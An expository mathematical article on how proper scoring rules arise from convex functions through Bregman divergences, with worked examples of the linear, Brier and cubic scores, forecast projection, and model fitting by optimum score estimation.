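# How Proper Scoring Rules Are Built from Convex Functions: Bregman Divergences and the Logarithmic Score

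## What a scoring rule is and why some reward dishonest forecasts

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast after the event. If a weather service announces a 70% chance of rain, the formula combines that probability with whether it rained to produce a single number. Scoring rules began in meteorology (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*). Economists now use them to elicit people's beliefs, statisticians use them to fit models, and forecasting tournaments such as Metaculus use them to rank entrants. Carvalho (2016), in *An Overview of Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, collected 201 articles published between 1950 and 2015 and found that the most popular areas of application were weather and climate, prediction markets, psychology, and energy.

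Forecasters usually know the scoring formula in advance, so they can tailor their forecasts to it instead of reporting what they believe. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that weather forecasters were "hedging" or "playing the system", because it was often easier to work out how a forecast would affect the score than to analyse the weather. A useful rule must give forecasters their best expected score when they report the probability they actually believe. Several rules that look sensible fail to do this.

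### Forecasts, scores and honesty

Suppose that exactly one of m outcomes will occur. The forecaster states a probability vector p = (p_1, …, p_m), a list of m nonnegative numbers that add up to 1. The set of all such vectors is the probability simplex. With two outcomes, the simplex is a line segment, because the first probability determines the second. With three, it is a triangle, and each corner is a forecast that gives one outcome probability 1. For a yes/no event, p can also denote just the probability of "yes".

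A scoring rule S attaches a reward S(p, i) to every forecast p and every outcome i. Nobody knows i when the forecaster speaks, so the forecaster has to think in averages. If the outcomes follow the distribution q, the expected score of the forecast p is

S(p, q) = q_1 S(p, 1) + q_2 S(p, 2) + … + q_m S(p, m).

In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call a scoring rule proper if S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every p and q, so that no forecast has a higher expected score than the true distribution q. The rule is strictly proper if equality holds only when p = q, so that every other forecast has a lower expected score. The expected score of an honest forecast, S(q, q), depends only on q and is usually written G(q).

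The distribution q can be read in two ways. If q is the forecaster's private belief, the inequality is about honesty, because someone who believes q expects a worse score from reporting anything else. If q is the actual frequencies of events, the inequality is about accuracy. *Proper Scoring Rules* (Shalizi, 2026) sets both readings as exercises. In one, two people forecast the same long run of independent yes/no events, and only one has the probability right. Under a strictly proper rule, that person ends up with the better average score, because the average over many events approaches its expected value.

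The claim that a proper scoring rule encourages honesty also assumes that the forecaster cares only about the expected score, as Border makes explicit in *Convexity and incentive design*. A forecaster who dislikes risk may give up some expected pay by misreporting to even out the payments. If the payer knows how the forecaster values money, the payer can fix this by choosing payments whose value to the forecaster, rather than cash amount, follows the rule.

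The word "strictly" matters in practice because a rule can be proper without rewarding honesty over other reports. Border points out that a rule paying the same amount whatever happens is proper, since no report earns more than the honest one. A less trivial example is the zero-one score, which pays 1 if the outcome with the highest stated probability occurs and 0 otherwise. A forecaster who believes an event has probability 0.7 expects to earn 0.7 with any report above one half, so reporting 0.51 or 0.99 is as good as reporting 0.7. Turned into a penalty, this score is the misclassification rate, which *Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2018) describes as the most popular performance measure in binary classification.

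Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number does not change how reports rank by expected reward, and neither does adding an amount that depends only on the outcome. A payer can therefore convert points to dollars or add a flat fee without changing the forecaster's incentives.

### The linear score

The obvious way to reward a forecaster is the linear score, S(p, i) = p_i, which is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome i that occurred. If an event occurs, someone who gave it a 90% chance scores 0.90, and someone who gave it 20% scores 0.20.

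Take a forecaster who believes that rain has probability 0.7 and who reports p. Rain brings a payment of p and a dry day brings 1 − p, so the expected pay is

0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p.

| Report p | Pay if it rains | Pay if it stays dry | Expected pay at belief 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 (honest) | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.70 |

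The expected pay rises all the way to p = 1, so the best report is certainty. For any belief q, the expected pay is (1 − q) + (2q − 1)p, which is a straight line in p. The best report is therefore 1 when q is above one half and 0 when q is below it. When q is exactly one half, every report has the same expected pay. Forecasters with beliefs of 0.51 and 0.99 would both report 1, so a reader could not tell their beliefs apart.

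Penalising the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome (coded 1 or 0) also rewards dishonest forecasts. Brehmer and Gneiting find that two measures currently used in machine learning, the mean probability rate and the mean absolute error, are both improper, and that the best report under either is 0 or 1. For yes/no events the two measures are identical. For a forecast of p, both equal 1 − p if the event happens and p if it does not, which is 1 minus the linear score.

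The same defect remains when there are more outcomes. In *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*, Yudkowsky imagines a lamp that flashes red 60% of the time and blue and green 20% each. A player divides a dollar of play money among the colours and receives, in real money, the amount placed on the colour that flashes. Honest bets of 60, 20 and 20 cents earn 60 cents six times in ten and 20 cents four times in ten, an average of 44 cents. Betting the whole dollar on red earns an average of 60 cents. In general, honest bets earn an average equal to the sum of the squares of the q_i, while betting everything on the most likely outcome earns an average equal to the largest q_i. The first average never exceeds the second, and the two are equal only if the player gives the same probability to every outcome they think possible.

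People often fail to exploit an improper rule. Yudkowsky recounts a 1966 experiment in which Tversky and Edwards showed subjects a random sequence of cards, 70% blue and 30% red, and asked them to guess each next card. The subjects guessed blue about 70% of the time, and only about 76% of the time when each correct guess earned a nickel. Guessing blue at rate p has the same expected return as reporting p under the linear score, so subjects who matched the frequencies could expect to be right 58% of the time, when guessing blue on every card would have made them right 70% of the time. An improper rule therefore does not guarantee dishonest reports, but it removes the reason for trusting them, because under the linear score a forecaster who does the arithmetic will put all the probability on the most likely outcome, and so will an algorithm that adjusts its forecasts to raise the score.

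If the outcome is a real number, the forecaster can always raise the expected score by exaggerating further. The forecast is now a density, a curve whose area over an interval gives the probability of that interval, and the linear score is the height of the curve at the observed value. Gneiting and Raftery consider a forecaster whose belief is the standard bell curve. Reporting that belief honestly scores about 0.28 on average. A flat density on a short interval around zero scores more whenever the interval extends less than about 0.83 to either side, and narrowing it further raises the average towards 0.40, the bell curve's peak height. No density attains that limit, so no best report exists.

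Brier instead proposed a penalty, the sum of the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the outcome, with what happened coded as 1 and everything else as 0. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2. Brier's paper works through ten actual forecasts of rain or no rain, with rain on three of the ten occasions, and their average score is 0.19. A forecaster who could not tell one occasion from another would score 0.42 by giving rain a probability of 0.3 every time, 0.44 by saying 0.2 every time, and 0.60 by saying 0 every time. The linear score, where higher is better, instead favors always saying 0, which scores 0.70, over always saying 0.3, which scores 0.58.

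### From Brier to the present

It is debatable whether Brier's 1950 paper proved that the squared penalty rewards honesty. Waghmare and Ziegel credit it with the result, while Border finds its argument hard to follow. Border's doubt seems fair, because the paper says that it is "easy to show" that the observed frequencies are the best constant forecast, but otherwise appeals mostly to a forecaster's experience with the score. In 1952 I. J. Good proved that the logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is strictly proper. In 1956 John McCarthy stated without proof that the proper rules are the ones that come from convex functions, and Hendrickson and Buehler supplied a full proof in 1971. Bregman published what is now called the Bregman divergence, which plays a large part in optimisation, in 1967, and Winkler and Murphy apparently coined the term "proper"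 in 1968. Savage's 1971 paper made scoring rules a foundation for the theory of subjective probability. Gneiting and Raftery's 2007 paper extended McCarthy's characterisation from finite lists of outcomes to general outcome spaces, and Waghmare and Ziegel's 2025 review gives as much space to estimating distributions as to grading forecasts.

### Convex functions and their tangents

Convexity matters because, for any fixed report, the expected score is a linear function of the belief q, so its graph can be tangent to a convex curve.

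A function G of one variable is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line between two of its points. In symbols, for any a and b and any λ between 0 and 1,

G((1 − λ)a + λb) ≤ (1 − λ)G(a) + λG(b).

It is strictly convex if, for distinct a and b, the graph lies below that line everywhere between them. The function x² is strictly convex, while a straight line is convex but not strictly so.

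The tangent to G at p is the line with the same value and slope as G there. Its height at x is G(p) + G′(p)(x − p), where G′(p) is the derivative of G at p. The tangent to a convex function never rises above the graph, and if the function is strictly convex, the two meet only at p. For G(x) = x² and p = 0.5, the value is 0.25 and the slope is 1, so the tangent is x − 0.25. The tangent is 0.45 at x = 0.7, where the graph is 0.49, and −0.05 at x = 0.2, where the graph is 0.04.

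Some convex functions have corners. Under the zero-one score, an honest forecaster with belief q expects a score equal to the larger of q and 1 − q, and the graph of that function is a V with its corner at q = 1/2. Any line through the corner with a slope from −1 to 1 stays on or below the graph. Each of these slopes is called a subgradient, which means the slope of a line that touches a convex function at a given point and never rises above it. At a smooth interior point, the only subgradient is the ordinary derivative.

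For probability vectors the picture is the same with more directions to move in. The gradient of G at p is the list of its slopes G′_1(p), …, G′_m(p), one for each coordinate, and the tangent line becomes a tangent plane, whose height at q is

G(p) + G′_1(p)(q_1 − p_1) + … + G′_m(p)(q_m − p_m).

The sum of squares, G(p) = p_1² + … + p_m², has slopes 2p_1, …, 2p_m. At the uniform forecast (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), G is 1/3 and all three slopes are 2/3. The tangent plane at that forecast also has height 1/3 at the lamp's frequencies (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), because the frequencies differ from the uniform forecast by amounts that sum to zero, so with equal slopes the correction terms cancel. G is 0.44 at the lamp's frequencies, above the plane as convexity requires. More generally, adding the same constant to every slope doesn't change the plane's height at any probability vector, because the differences between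 two probability vectors always sum to zero.

### Signs and letters

Throughout, q is the true distribution, p is the forecast, and a higher score is better unless the word "loss" appears. Waghmare and Ziegel observe that most recent work minimises a loss instead, and they do the same. This reverses every sign, so the best forecast has the lowest expected value, and the convex G is replaced by the concave function −G, whose tangents never pass below it. They call −G the entropy of the rule, whereas Gneiting and Raftery use "generalized entropy function" for G itself.

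Notation also varies. Border and Shalizi both write p for the belief and q for the report, and some authors put the outcome before the forecast inside the brackets. In statistics, "score" often means the gradient of a log density. The quickest way to determine an unfamiliar formula's orientation is to evaluate it for a forecast that was certain and right. If the result is the smallest value the formula can take, as with Brier's 0, the formula is a loss.

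## First step: measure the gap between a convex function and its tangent

Choose a point p on the graph of a smooth convex function G, draw the tangent there, and use the tangent to predict the value of G at another point q. The prediction is either exactly right or too low. The shortfall is the Bregman divergence:

D(q, p) = G(q) − G(p) − ⟨∇G(p), q − p⟩.

Here ∇G(p) is the gradient of G at p, and the angle brackets mean to multiply matching coordinates and add the results. When p and q are single numbers, the last term is G′(p)(q − p). Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, describes the divergence as the vertical distance at q between the graph of G and its tangent plane at p. If G has a kink at p, a chosen subgradient replaces the gradient, as in *Bregman divergences and error control via convex duality* (2026).

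When q is the truth and p is the forecast, D(q, p) measures how wrong the forecast is. So D must never be negative, and it should be zero only when the forecast is right.

### Why the gap is never negative

Take any λ between 0 and 1 and go a fraction λ of the way from p to q. The definition of convexity then gives

G(p + λ(q − p)) ≤ G(p) + λ(G(q) − G(p)).

Subtract G(p) from both sides and divide by λ:

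[G(p + λ(q − p)) − G(p)] / λ ≤ G(q) − G(p).

The left side is G's average rate of change over the first part of the path. As λ shrinks to zero, it approaches the rate of change at p, which is ⟨∇G(p), q − p⟩. The inequality still holds in the limit, so ⟨∇G(p), q − p⟩ ≤ G(q) − G(p), which is the same as D(q, p) ≥ 0.

Suppose that G is strictly convex and that D(q, p) = 0 for some q different from p. The tangent at p then meets the graph at both p and q, so it contains the line segment joining those two points. Because G is strictly convex, its graph lies below this segment at the midpoint, and therefore below the tangent. This contradicts the first half of the proof, so D(q, p) is zero only when q = p.

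Strictness is necessary because if G has a straight stretch, any two points on it have divergence zero, and D does not distinguish a wrong forecast from a right one there. Convexity itself is also necessary. *A note on the quasiconvex Jensen divergences and the quasiconvex Bregman divergences* (2019) points out that a differentiable function on a convex domain is convex exactly when its divergence is never negative. With G(p) = −p², for instance, D(q, p) is −(q − p)², which is negative for every wrong forecast and would rank them all above the correct one.

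### Two worked cases

For the sum of squares, substituting the slopes 2p_1, …, 2p_m into the definition and collecting terms gives

D(q, p) = (q_1 − p_1)² + … + (q_m − p_m)²,

the squared distance between the two vectors. If the truth is q = (0.7, 0.3) and the forecast is p = (0.5, 0.5), then G(q) = 0.58 and G(p) = 0.50. Both slopes at p are 1, so the correction term is 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 and the divergence is 0.08.

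The second case is the cubic G(p) = p³, where p is a single number between 0 and 1, the probability of "yes". Its slope is 3p², which increases throughout the interval, so the function is strictly convex there. The divergence is

D(q, p) = q³ − p³ − 3p²(q − p) = (q − p)²(q + 2p).

| G | Tangent drawn at p | Measured at q | G(q) | Height of tangent at q | D(q, p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.7, 0.3) | 0.580 | 0.500 | 0.080 |
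| Cubic | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.343 | 0.275 | 0.068 |
| Cubic | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.049 | 0.076 |

The last two rows use the same pair of numbers in opposite order. The divergence is 0.068 when the forecast is 0.5 and the truth is 0.7, but 0.076 when the forecast is 0.7 and the truth is 0.5. Because the order of the arguments matters, a Bregman divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

Only quadratic functions escape this asymmetry. For a function of one variable, setting D(q, p) equal to D(p, q) and rearranging gives

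2(G(q) − G(p)) = (G′(p) + G′(q))(q − p).

Differentiating with respect to q and solving for G′(p) gives G′(p) = G′(q) − G″(q)(q − p). With q held fixed, the right side is a straight line in p, so G′ is linear and G is quadratic. For several variables, Neyman names the sum of squares as the only exception, which is slightly too narrow. Ovcharov (2015), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Bregman Divergences*, cites a proof that the symmetric divergences are the weighted squared distances, in which some directions may count more than others.

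### Changes to G that make no difference

Adding an affine function (a constant plus a fixed multiple of each coordinate) to G leaves the divergence unchanged. If we replace G(x) with G(x) + ⟨a, x⟩ + b, the difference G(q) − G(p) changes by ⟨a, q − p⟩. The gradient changes by a, so the gradient term that D subtracts also changes by ⟨a, q − p⟩, and the two changes cancel. Geometrically, the graph and its tangents shift or tilt together, so the gap between them stays the same.

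Multiplying G by a positive number c multiplies both the function and its gradient by c, and therefore D as well.

These two facts explain why, for a yes/no event, the sum of squares has twice the divergence of p². With forecast (p, 1 − p), the sum of squares is 2p² − 2p + 1. The single-variable function p² has divergence (0.7 − 0.5)² = 0.04 at the same truth and forecast. Doubling the function doubles the divergence to 0.08, and adding −2p + 1 doesn't change it because that term is affine.

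Adding an affine function is also the only way to change G without changing the divergence, because the divergence determines G up to an affine term. For a fixed reference point a, D(q, a) as a function of q is G(q) minus the tangent at a. It therefore differs from G by an affine function and, as Ovcharov notes, generates the same divergence. For the cubic with a = 0.5, it is q³ − 0.75q + 0.25, which is 0 at 0.5 and 0.068 at 0.7.

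The scale of G is arbitrary, so the cubic's 0.068 can't be compared with the sum of squares' 0.080. Errors measured with the same G can be compared. Under the cubic, the second error in the table is about 12% worse than the first, and rescaling G doesn't change that percentage.

### Why the truth goes first

D(q, p) is G(q) minus the height at q of the tangent plane at p. For fixed p, that height is affine in q, and G is convex, so D is always convex in its first argument.

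The tangent touches G at the second argument, p, so changing p changes both the height and the slope of the tangent. For a function of one variable, the derivative of D(q, p) with respect to p is G″(p)(p − q), and the second derivative is G″(p) + G‴(p)(p − q). For the cubic, this second derivative equals 12p − 6q, which is negative whenever p is less than half of q.

Under the cubic, the divergence D is not convex in the forecast p. Suppose the true probability is 0.7, one forecaster says 0 and another says 0.4. Their divergences are 0.343 and 0.135, which average 0.239. The average of the two forecasts is 0.2, and its divergence is 0.275. If D were convex in p, that divergence would be at most 0.239.

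The derivative G″(p)(p − q) is never positive when p is below q and never negative when p is above q. Moving a forecast further from the truth in the same direction therefore never reduces the divergence, even where the divergence is not convex in p.

A stronger property is joint convexity, which means that D is convex in both arguments together. *On the joint convexity of the Bregman divergence of matrices* (2014) gives a test due to Bauschke and Borwein: for a function G on an interval, D is jointly convex exactly when 1/G″ is concave. D is therefore jointly convex for p², where 1/G″ is the constant 1/2, but not for the cubic, where 1/G″ is 1/(6p), which is not concave.

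There is a statistical reason for the order as well. Suppose that the truth q varies from day to day around an average q̄, while the forecaster must give the same p every day. The average of q − p is q̄ − p, so the average divergence splits into two parts:

average of D(q, p) = average of D(q, q̄) + D(q̄, p).

The forecaster controls only the second part, which is smallest at p = q̄. Neyman credits Banerjee and colleagues with this result, that the mean minimises the expected divergence for every convex G. The result depends on the order of the divergence's arguments. If the true probability of rain is 0.2 on half of all days and 0.8 on the other half, the best constant forecast under the cubic is 0.5. With the arguments swapped, the minimum falls where p² equals the average of q², so a forecaster minimising that version would report about 0.58 for an event that happens half the time.

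Neyman's rule of thumb is to put the better-informed estimate first. Ovcharov also puts the truth first but calls it p, while Waghmare and Ziegel put the forecast first.

### Small errors

When the forecast is close to the truth, the divergence depends almost entirely on the second derivative of G. For a function of one variable, start from the fact that the change in G is the integral of its slope:

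D(q, p) = ∫ from p to q of [G′(t) − G′(p)] dt.

The bracket is itself the integral of G″ from p to t. Exchanging the order of integration gives an exact formula:

D(q, p) = ∫ from p to q of (q − t) G″(t) dt.

If q is close to p, G″ barely changes over the interval and can come outside the integral as G″(p). What remains is the integral of q − t, which is the area of a triangle with base and height |q − p|, or ½(q − p)². Hence

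D(q, p) ≈ ½ G″(p)(q − p)².

With several outcomes, the same argument along the line from p to q gives ½ Σ_i Σ_j G″_ij(p)(q_i − p_i)(q_j − p_j), where G″_ij is the second derivative of G with respect to coordinates i and j.

The 2025 review by Waghmare and Ziegel gives a factor of one quarter where this derivation gives one half. Their quadratic score confirms that one half is correct. Its second derivative is constant, so the approximation should be exact, but theirs is half the exact divergence, which they give elsewhere in the review as the integral of (p − q)². The error appears to come from their appendix, where the remainder in Taylor's formula has an extra ½ in front of an integral that already supplies that factor. Their formula also needs a minus sign, because they use −G, whose second derivative is negative.

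For the cubic, G″(0.5) = 3. With a truth of 0.7 and a forecast of 0.5, the approximation gives ½ × 3 × 0.04 = 0.060, compared with the exact 0.068. With a truth of 0.51 and the same forecast, it gives 0.000150, compared with 0.000151. As the error shrinks, the asymmetry shrinks faster than the divergence, because under the cubic D(q, p) and D(p, q) differ by the cube of the error. An error one tenth the size has about a hundredth of the divergence and a thousandth of the asymmetry.

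The second derivative thus determines the penalty for a small error at each point. Under the sum of squares, the penalty for an error of a given size is the same everywhere. Under the cubic, it is 3p times the squared error, so the penalty for being off by 0.01 is about nine times as large near 0.9 as near 0.1. Dawid (2006), in *The geometry of proper scoring rules*, describes this geometrically. A scoring rule gives rise to a Riemannian metric, which is a way of measuring length that can vary from place to place.

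### Three points and projection

For larger errors there is an exact relation among any three points. Writing out the definitions and cancelling terms gives

D(q, p) = D(q, r) + D(r, p) + ⟨∇G(r) − ∇G(p), q − r⟩.

For the sum of squares, the last term is 2⟨r − p, q − r⟩, and the identity is the law of cosines. If the last term is zero, the divergences of the two steps add up to the direct divergence, as in the Pythagorean theorem. If it is positive, the direct divergence is larger than that sum, which violates the triangle inequality that a true distance must satisfy. For the cubic, going from 0.7 to 0.5 by way of 0.6 gives 0.019 + 0.016 = 0.035, about half of the direct divergence of 0.068.

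The identity is most useful when the truth is known to lie in some set of distributions and the forecast p lies outside it. Assume that G is strictly convex and that the set is closed (it contains its boundary) and convex (it contains the segment between any two of its members). The projection of p is the member r of the set with the smallest D(r, p). Predd, Seiringer and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, prove that there is exactly one such r, provided the gradient stays finite up to the boundary, and that every q in the set satisfies

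D(q, p) ≥ D(q, r) + D(r, p).

This follows because moving from r a little way towards q stays inside the set, so it cannot reduce the divergence from p. The rate of change of that divergence at r, in the direction of q, is therefore at least zero, and this rate is the last term of the three-point identity.

Replacing p with its projection r therefore lowers the divergence by at least D(r, p), whichever member q of the set is the truth, so we can make this improvement without knowing q.

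Equality holds when the set is flat around r, because a move in the opposite direction is then also possible and the rate must be zero. For example, a forecaster might know only that the lamp flashes red 60% of the time. Under the sum of squares, the uniform forecast projects to (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), at a divergence of 0.107. If the true frequencies were (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the projected forecast would have a divergence of 0.020, and the uniform forecast would have a divergence of 0.107 + 0.020 = 0.127.

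Predd and colleagues apply the inequality to forecasts that contradict themselves. Suppose event E can happen only if event F does, and a forecaster gives E a probability of 0.95 and F a probability of 0.55. No probability distribution allows this, because E cannot be more likely than F. The consistent forecasts form a triangle in the unit square. With the sum of squares as the convex function, projecting the forecast onto this triangle gives both events a probability of 0.75, at a divergence of 0.08. The triangle's corners are the possible outcomes, coded as 1 for true and 0 for false, so the inequality applies to them too.

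| What happens | Penalty for (0.95, 0.55) | Penalty for (0.75, 0.75) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| E and F both happen | 0.205 | 0.125 | 0.080 |
| F happens without E | 1.105 | 0.625 | 0.480 |
| Neither happens | 1.205 | 1.125 | 0.080 |

The projected forecast has the lower squared error in every case, by at least the guaranteed 0.08. With the cubic summed over the two events, the projection moves to about 0.776 for each, but the guarantee has the same form. Predd and colleagues prove that, for every continuous, strictly proper rule summed over events, any inconsistent forecast has a consistent alternative that scores better whatever happens, and no other forecast does at least as well as a consistent forecast in every case.

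## Second step: turn the divergence into a score that needs only observed outcomes

We cannot score a forecaster directly by the divergence D(q, p), because computing it requires the true distribution q, and we observe only which outcome occurred. However, the part of the divergence that depends on the forecast p is an average over outcomes, so we can score the forecast using only the term for the observed outcome.

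### Splitting the divergence

Group the terms of the definition like this:

D(q, p) = G(q) − [G(p) + ⟨∇G(p), q − p⟩].

The first term, G(q), is the same for every forecast p. The bracket is the height at q of the tangent plane to G at p. Minimising the divergence over forecasts therefore means maximising that height.

Write e_i for the probability vector that puts all probability on outcome i. These vectors are the corners of the simplex, and q is their weighted average, q_1 e_1 + … + q_m e_m. Because a plane is flat, its height at a weighted average of points is the same weighted average of its heights at those points:

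G(p) + ⟨∇G(p), q − p⟩ = Σ_i q_i [G(p) + ⟨∇G(p), e_i − p⟩].

The bracket on the right does not contain q, so it can serve as the reward:

S(p, i) = G(p) + ⟨∇G(p), e_i − p⟩.

To score a forecast, then, take the tangent plane to G at the forecast and read off its height at the corner for the outcome that occurred. If outcomes follow q, the expected score is the height of the plane at q, which is

S(p, q) = G(q) − D(q, p).

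An honest forecast has zero divergence, so its average score is G(q). Any other forecast p scores lower on average by D(q, p), which is positive when G is strictly convex, so the rule is strictly proper. If G is convex but linear in places, the rule is still proper, though some dishonest forecasts may have the same average score as the honest one. Conversely, under mild conditions, every proper rule comes from a convex function in this way.

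For a yes/no event with p as the probability of "yes", Gneiting and Raftery give the rule as

S(p, 1) = G(p) + (1 − p)G′(p) and S(p, 0) = G(p) − pG′(p).

These scores are the heights of the tangent line at 0 and 1. Adding an affine function ⟨a, x⟩ + b to G raises S(p, i) by a_i + b. That amount depends only on the outcome, so incentives stay the same, and so does the divergence.

If G has a corner at p, the scorer must choose a subgradient before seeing the outcome. For example, the convex function behind the zero-one score has a corner at 0.5. With slope 0 there, a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.5 whatever happens. If the scorer instead used slope 1 after rain and slope −1 after a dry day, the same forecast would always score 1, and forecasters would have no reason to report anything else. *Divergence and Sufficiency for Convex Optimization* (Harremoës, 2017) gives a similar example, in which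 the averaging argument fails because nothing fixes the slope at the corner.

Harremoës also writes the score in a second form, which follows from putting q = e_i in the identity above:

S(p, i) = G(e_i) − D(e_i, p).

The first term depends only on the outcome. Apart from that term, a proper score is the negative of D(e_i, p), the divergence computed as if the observed outcome had been certain. This divergence is a loss, and it is zero when the forecast gave the observed outcome probability 1.

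### The Brier score

For the sum of squares, the formula gives

S(p, i) = Σ_j p_j² + 2p_i − 2 Σ_j p_j² = 2p_i − Σ_j p_j².

The corresponding loss is the squared distance between the forecast and the corner e_i:

D(e_i, p) = (1 − p_i)² + Σ_{j≠i} p_j² = 1 − S(p, i).

This is Brier's 1950 penalty. In its reward form, the score still has a term proportional to p_i, like the linear score, but it also subtracts Σ_j p_j², which grows as the forecast becomes more concentrated. This subtraction repairs the linear score. For the lamp with frequencies (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), a forecast of certainty now has a lower expected score than a forecast of the frequencies themselves.

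| Forecast (red, blue, green) | Score if red | Score if blue | Score if green | Expected score | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.76 | −0.04 | −0.04 | 0.440 | 0 |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.333 | 0.107 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.200 | 0.240 |

In every row the expected score and the divergence add up to G(q) = 0.44. Under the linear score, the last forecast was the best of the three.

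Published Brier scores are on different scales. For a yes/no event, Waghmare and Ziegel use (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. This is half of Brier's original sum, which counts the error once for "yes" and once for "no". The ten rain forecasts that scored 0.19 in Brier's paper would score about 0.095 on Waghmare and Ziegel's scale. Harremoës divides Brier's sum by the number of outcomes, which also halves it for two outcomes and reduces it further for more.

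### The cubic rule

For a yes/no event and G(p) = p³, the slope is 3p², and the two-outcome formula gives

S(p, 1) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³,

S(p, 0) = p³ − 3p³ = −2p³.

If the true probability is q, the expected score is

q(3p² − 2p³) − (1 − q)2p³ = 3qp² − 2p³.

The derivative of the expected score in p is 6p(q − p), which is positive for forecasts between 0 and q and negative for forecasts above q. The expected score therefore peaks at p = q.

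| Report p | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry | Expected score at q = 0.7 | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | −0.250 | 0.275 | 0.068 |
| 0.7 (honest) | 0.784 | −0.686 | 0.343 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.972 | −1.458 | 0.243 | 0.100 |
| 1.0 | 1.000 | −2.000 | 0.100 | 0.243 |

The honest report scores 0.343 and the report of 0.5 scores 0.275. The difference, 0.068, is the divergence found earlier. Neither score column depends on q, so someone who doesn't know the true chance of rain can still apply the rule.

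The cubic penalizes the two mistakes unequally. A forecaster who reports 1 for a day that turns out dry scores 2 less than a correct report of 0 would have, while one who reports 0 for a day that turns out rainy scores only 1 less than a correct report of 1 would have. The Brier score penalizes both mistakes equally.

### From the expected score to a sample average

Suppose that a forecaster gives the same forecast p on n occasions, and that outcome i occurs on n_i of them. Write q̂ for the vector of observed frequencies n_i/n. The average score is Σ_i (n_i/n) S(p, i), which is the expected-score formula with q̂ in place of q. The earlier identity therefore holds for the data exactly:

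average score = G(q̂) − D(q̂, p).

The constant forecast with the highest average score is the one with the smallest divergence from the observed frequencies q̂. Under any strictly proper rule, that forecast is therefore q̂ itself.

Take an event that happened 7 times in 10. Under the cubic, a constant forecast of p has an average score of

0.7(3p² − 2p³) + 0.3(−2p³) = 2.1p² − 2p³,

whose derivative, 4.2p − 6p², is zero at p = 0.7. Under the Brier score, the average is 2.8p − 2p² − 0.4, with derivative 2.8 − 4p, which is also zero at 0.7.

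*A Characterization of Scoring Rules for Linear Properties* (Frongillo, 2012) motivates proper losses with the same exercise. Someone who wants to learn a coin's bias tosses it many times and looks for the report with the lowest average loss. With a strictly proper loss, that report is the observed frequency of heads, which approaches the true bias as the tosses accumulate.

Over a small number of trials, a worse forecast can score better. Suppose the true probability is 0.7. Over ten trials, a forecast of 0.7 scores better than a forecast of 0.5, under the score built from the cubic, only if the event happens at least 7 times. The chance of that is 65%, so the worse forecast scores better in about a third of ten-trial samples.

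### Fitting a model

Usually the forecast comes from a model with a parameter θ, which determines a distribution p_θ. We still choose the θ with the highest average score on the data. Gneiting and Raftery call this optimum score estimation. With the logarithmic score, it is maximum likelihood estimation. The estimator is an M-estimator because its criterion is a sum with one term for each observation. *The extended Bregman divergence and parametric estimation* (2021) notes this for Bregman divergences in general.

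Suppose first that the model is right, so that q = p_θ* for some parameter θ*. Suppose also that, for a large sample, the average score lies within some small ε of the expected score for every θ at once. With finitely many outcomes and bounded scores this holds automatically, since the observed frequencies approach the true ones. The estimate θ̂ has at least as high an average score as θ*. Its expected score can therefore fall short of that of θ* by at most 2ε. But this shortfall is the divergence, so

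D(q, p_θ̂) ≤ 2ε.

As the sample grows, ε shrinks to zero and the fitted distribution approaches the true one.

For θ̂ to approach θ*, different parameters must give different distributions, a condition called identifiability. The divergence must also stay above some positive value for parameters far from θ*. It does if the set of allowed parameters is closed and bounded and the divergence varies continuously with θ. *On minimum Bregman divergence inference* (2020) proves that, under identifiability, the method has a related property called Fisher consistency, which means that applying it to the true distribution instead of a sample returns the true parameter.

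Forecasts often depend on other information, such as the season or the air pressure. If x stands for that information, the model supplies a forecast p_θ(x), and the criterion is the average of S(p_θ(x_k), y_k) over the observed pairs (x_k, y_k). Its expected value is the average over x of

G(q(x)) − D(q(x), p_θ(x)),

where q(x) is the true distribution of the outcome given x. If the model can match q(x) for every x, no other choice has a higher expected score. Waghmare and Ziegel state the result in both directions: a rule is strictly proper exactly when the true conditional distributions, and no others, have the best expected score in every such problem.

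When there is only one observation for each value of x, *On minimum Bregman divergence inference* uses a point mass on that observation as the estimate of its distribution. For a finite list of outcomes, this means summing the losses D(e_i, p), where the point mass e_i replaces the unknown distribution. The method works because many observations share the same θ. A model free to choose a separate forecast for every x would put probability 1 on each observed outcome. It would score perfectly on the data without learning anything that helps predict new cases.

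### When the model is wrong

If no θ gives the true distribution, the expected score is still G(q) − D(q, p_θ). Under the same conditions, the estimate approaches the θ that minimizes D(q, p_θ), provided that there is only one. This limit can depend on the scoring rule, because the divergence depends on the convex function.

For example, suppose a model makes rain twice as likely on a winter day as on a summer day, with probabilities θ in summer and 2θ in winter. The true probabilities are 0.2 in summer and 0.8 in winter, and the data contain equal numbers of days from each season. Fitting θ with the Brier score gives θ = 0.36, and fitting it with the cubic score gives θ ≈ 0.378.

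| Rule | Fitted summer probability (truth 0.2) | Fitted winter probability (truth 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.360 | 0.720 |
| Cubic | 0.378 | 0.756 |

The cubic penalises errors more at high probabilities, so it fits winter more closely and summer less closely. The two answers would still differ with more data. If the true probabilities were 0.3 and 0.6, which do fit the assumption, both rules would give θ = 0.3.

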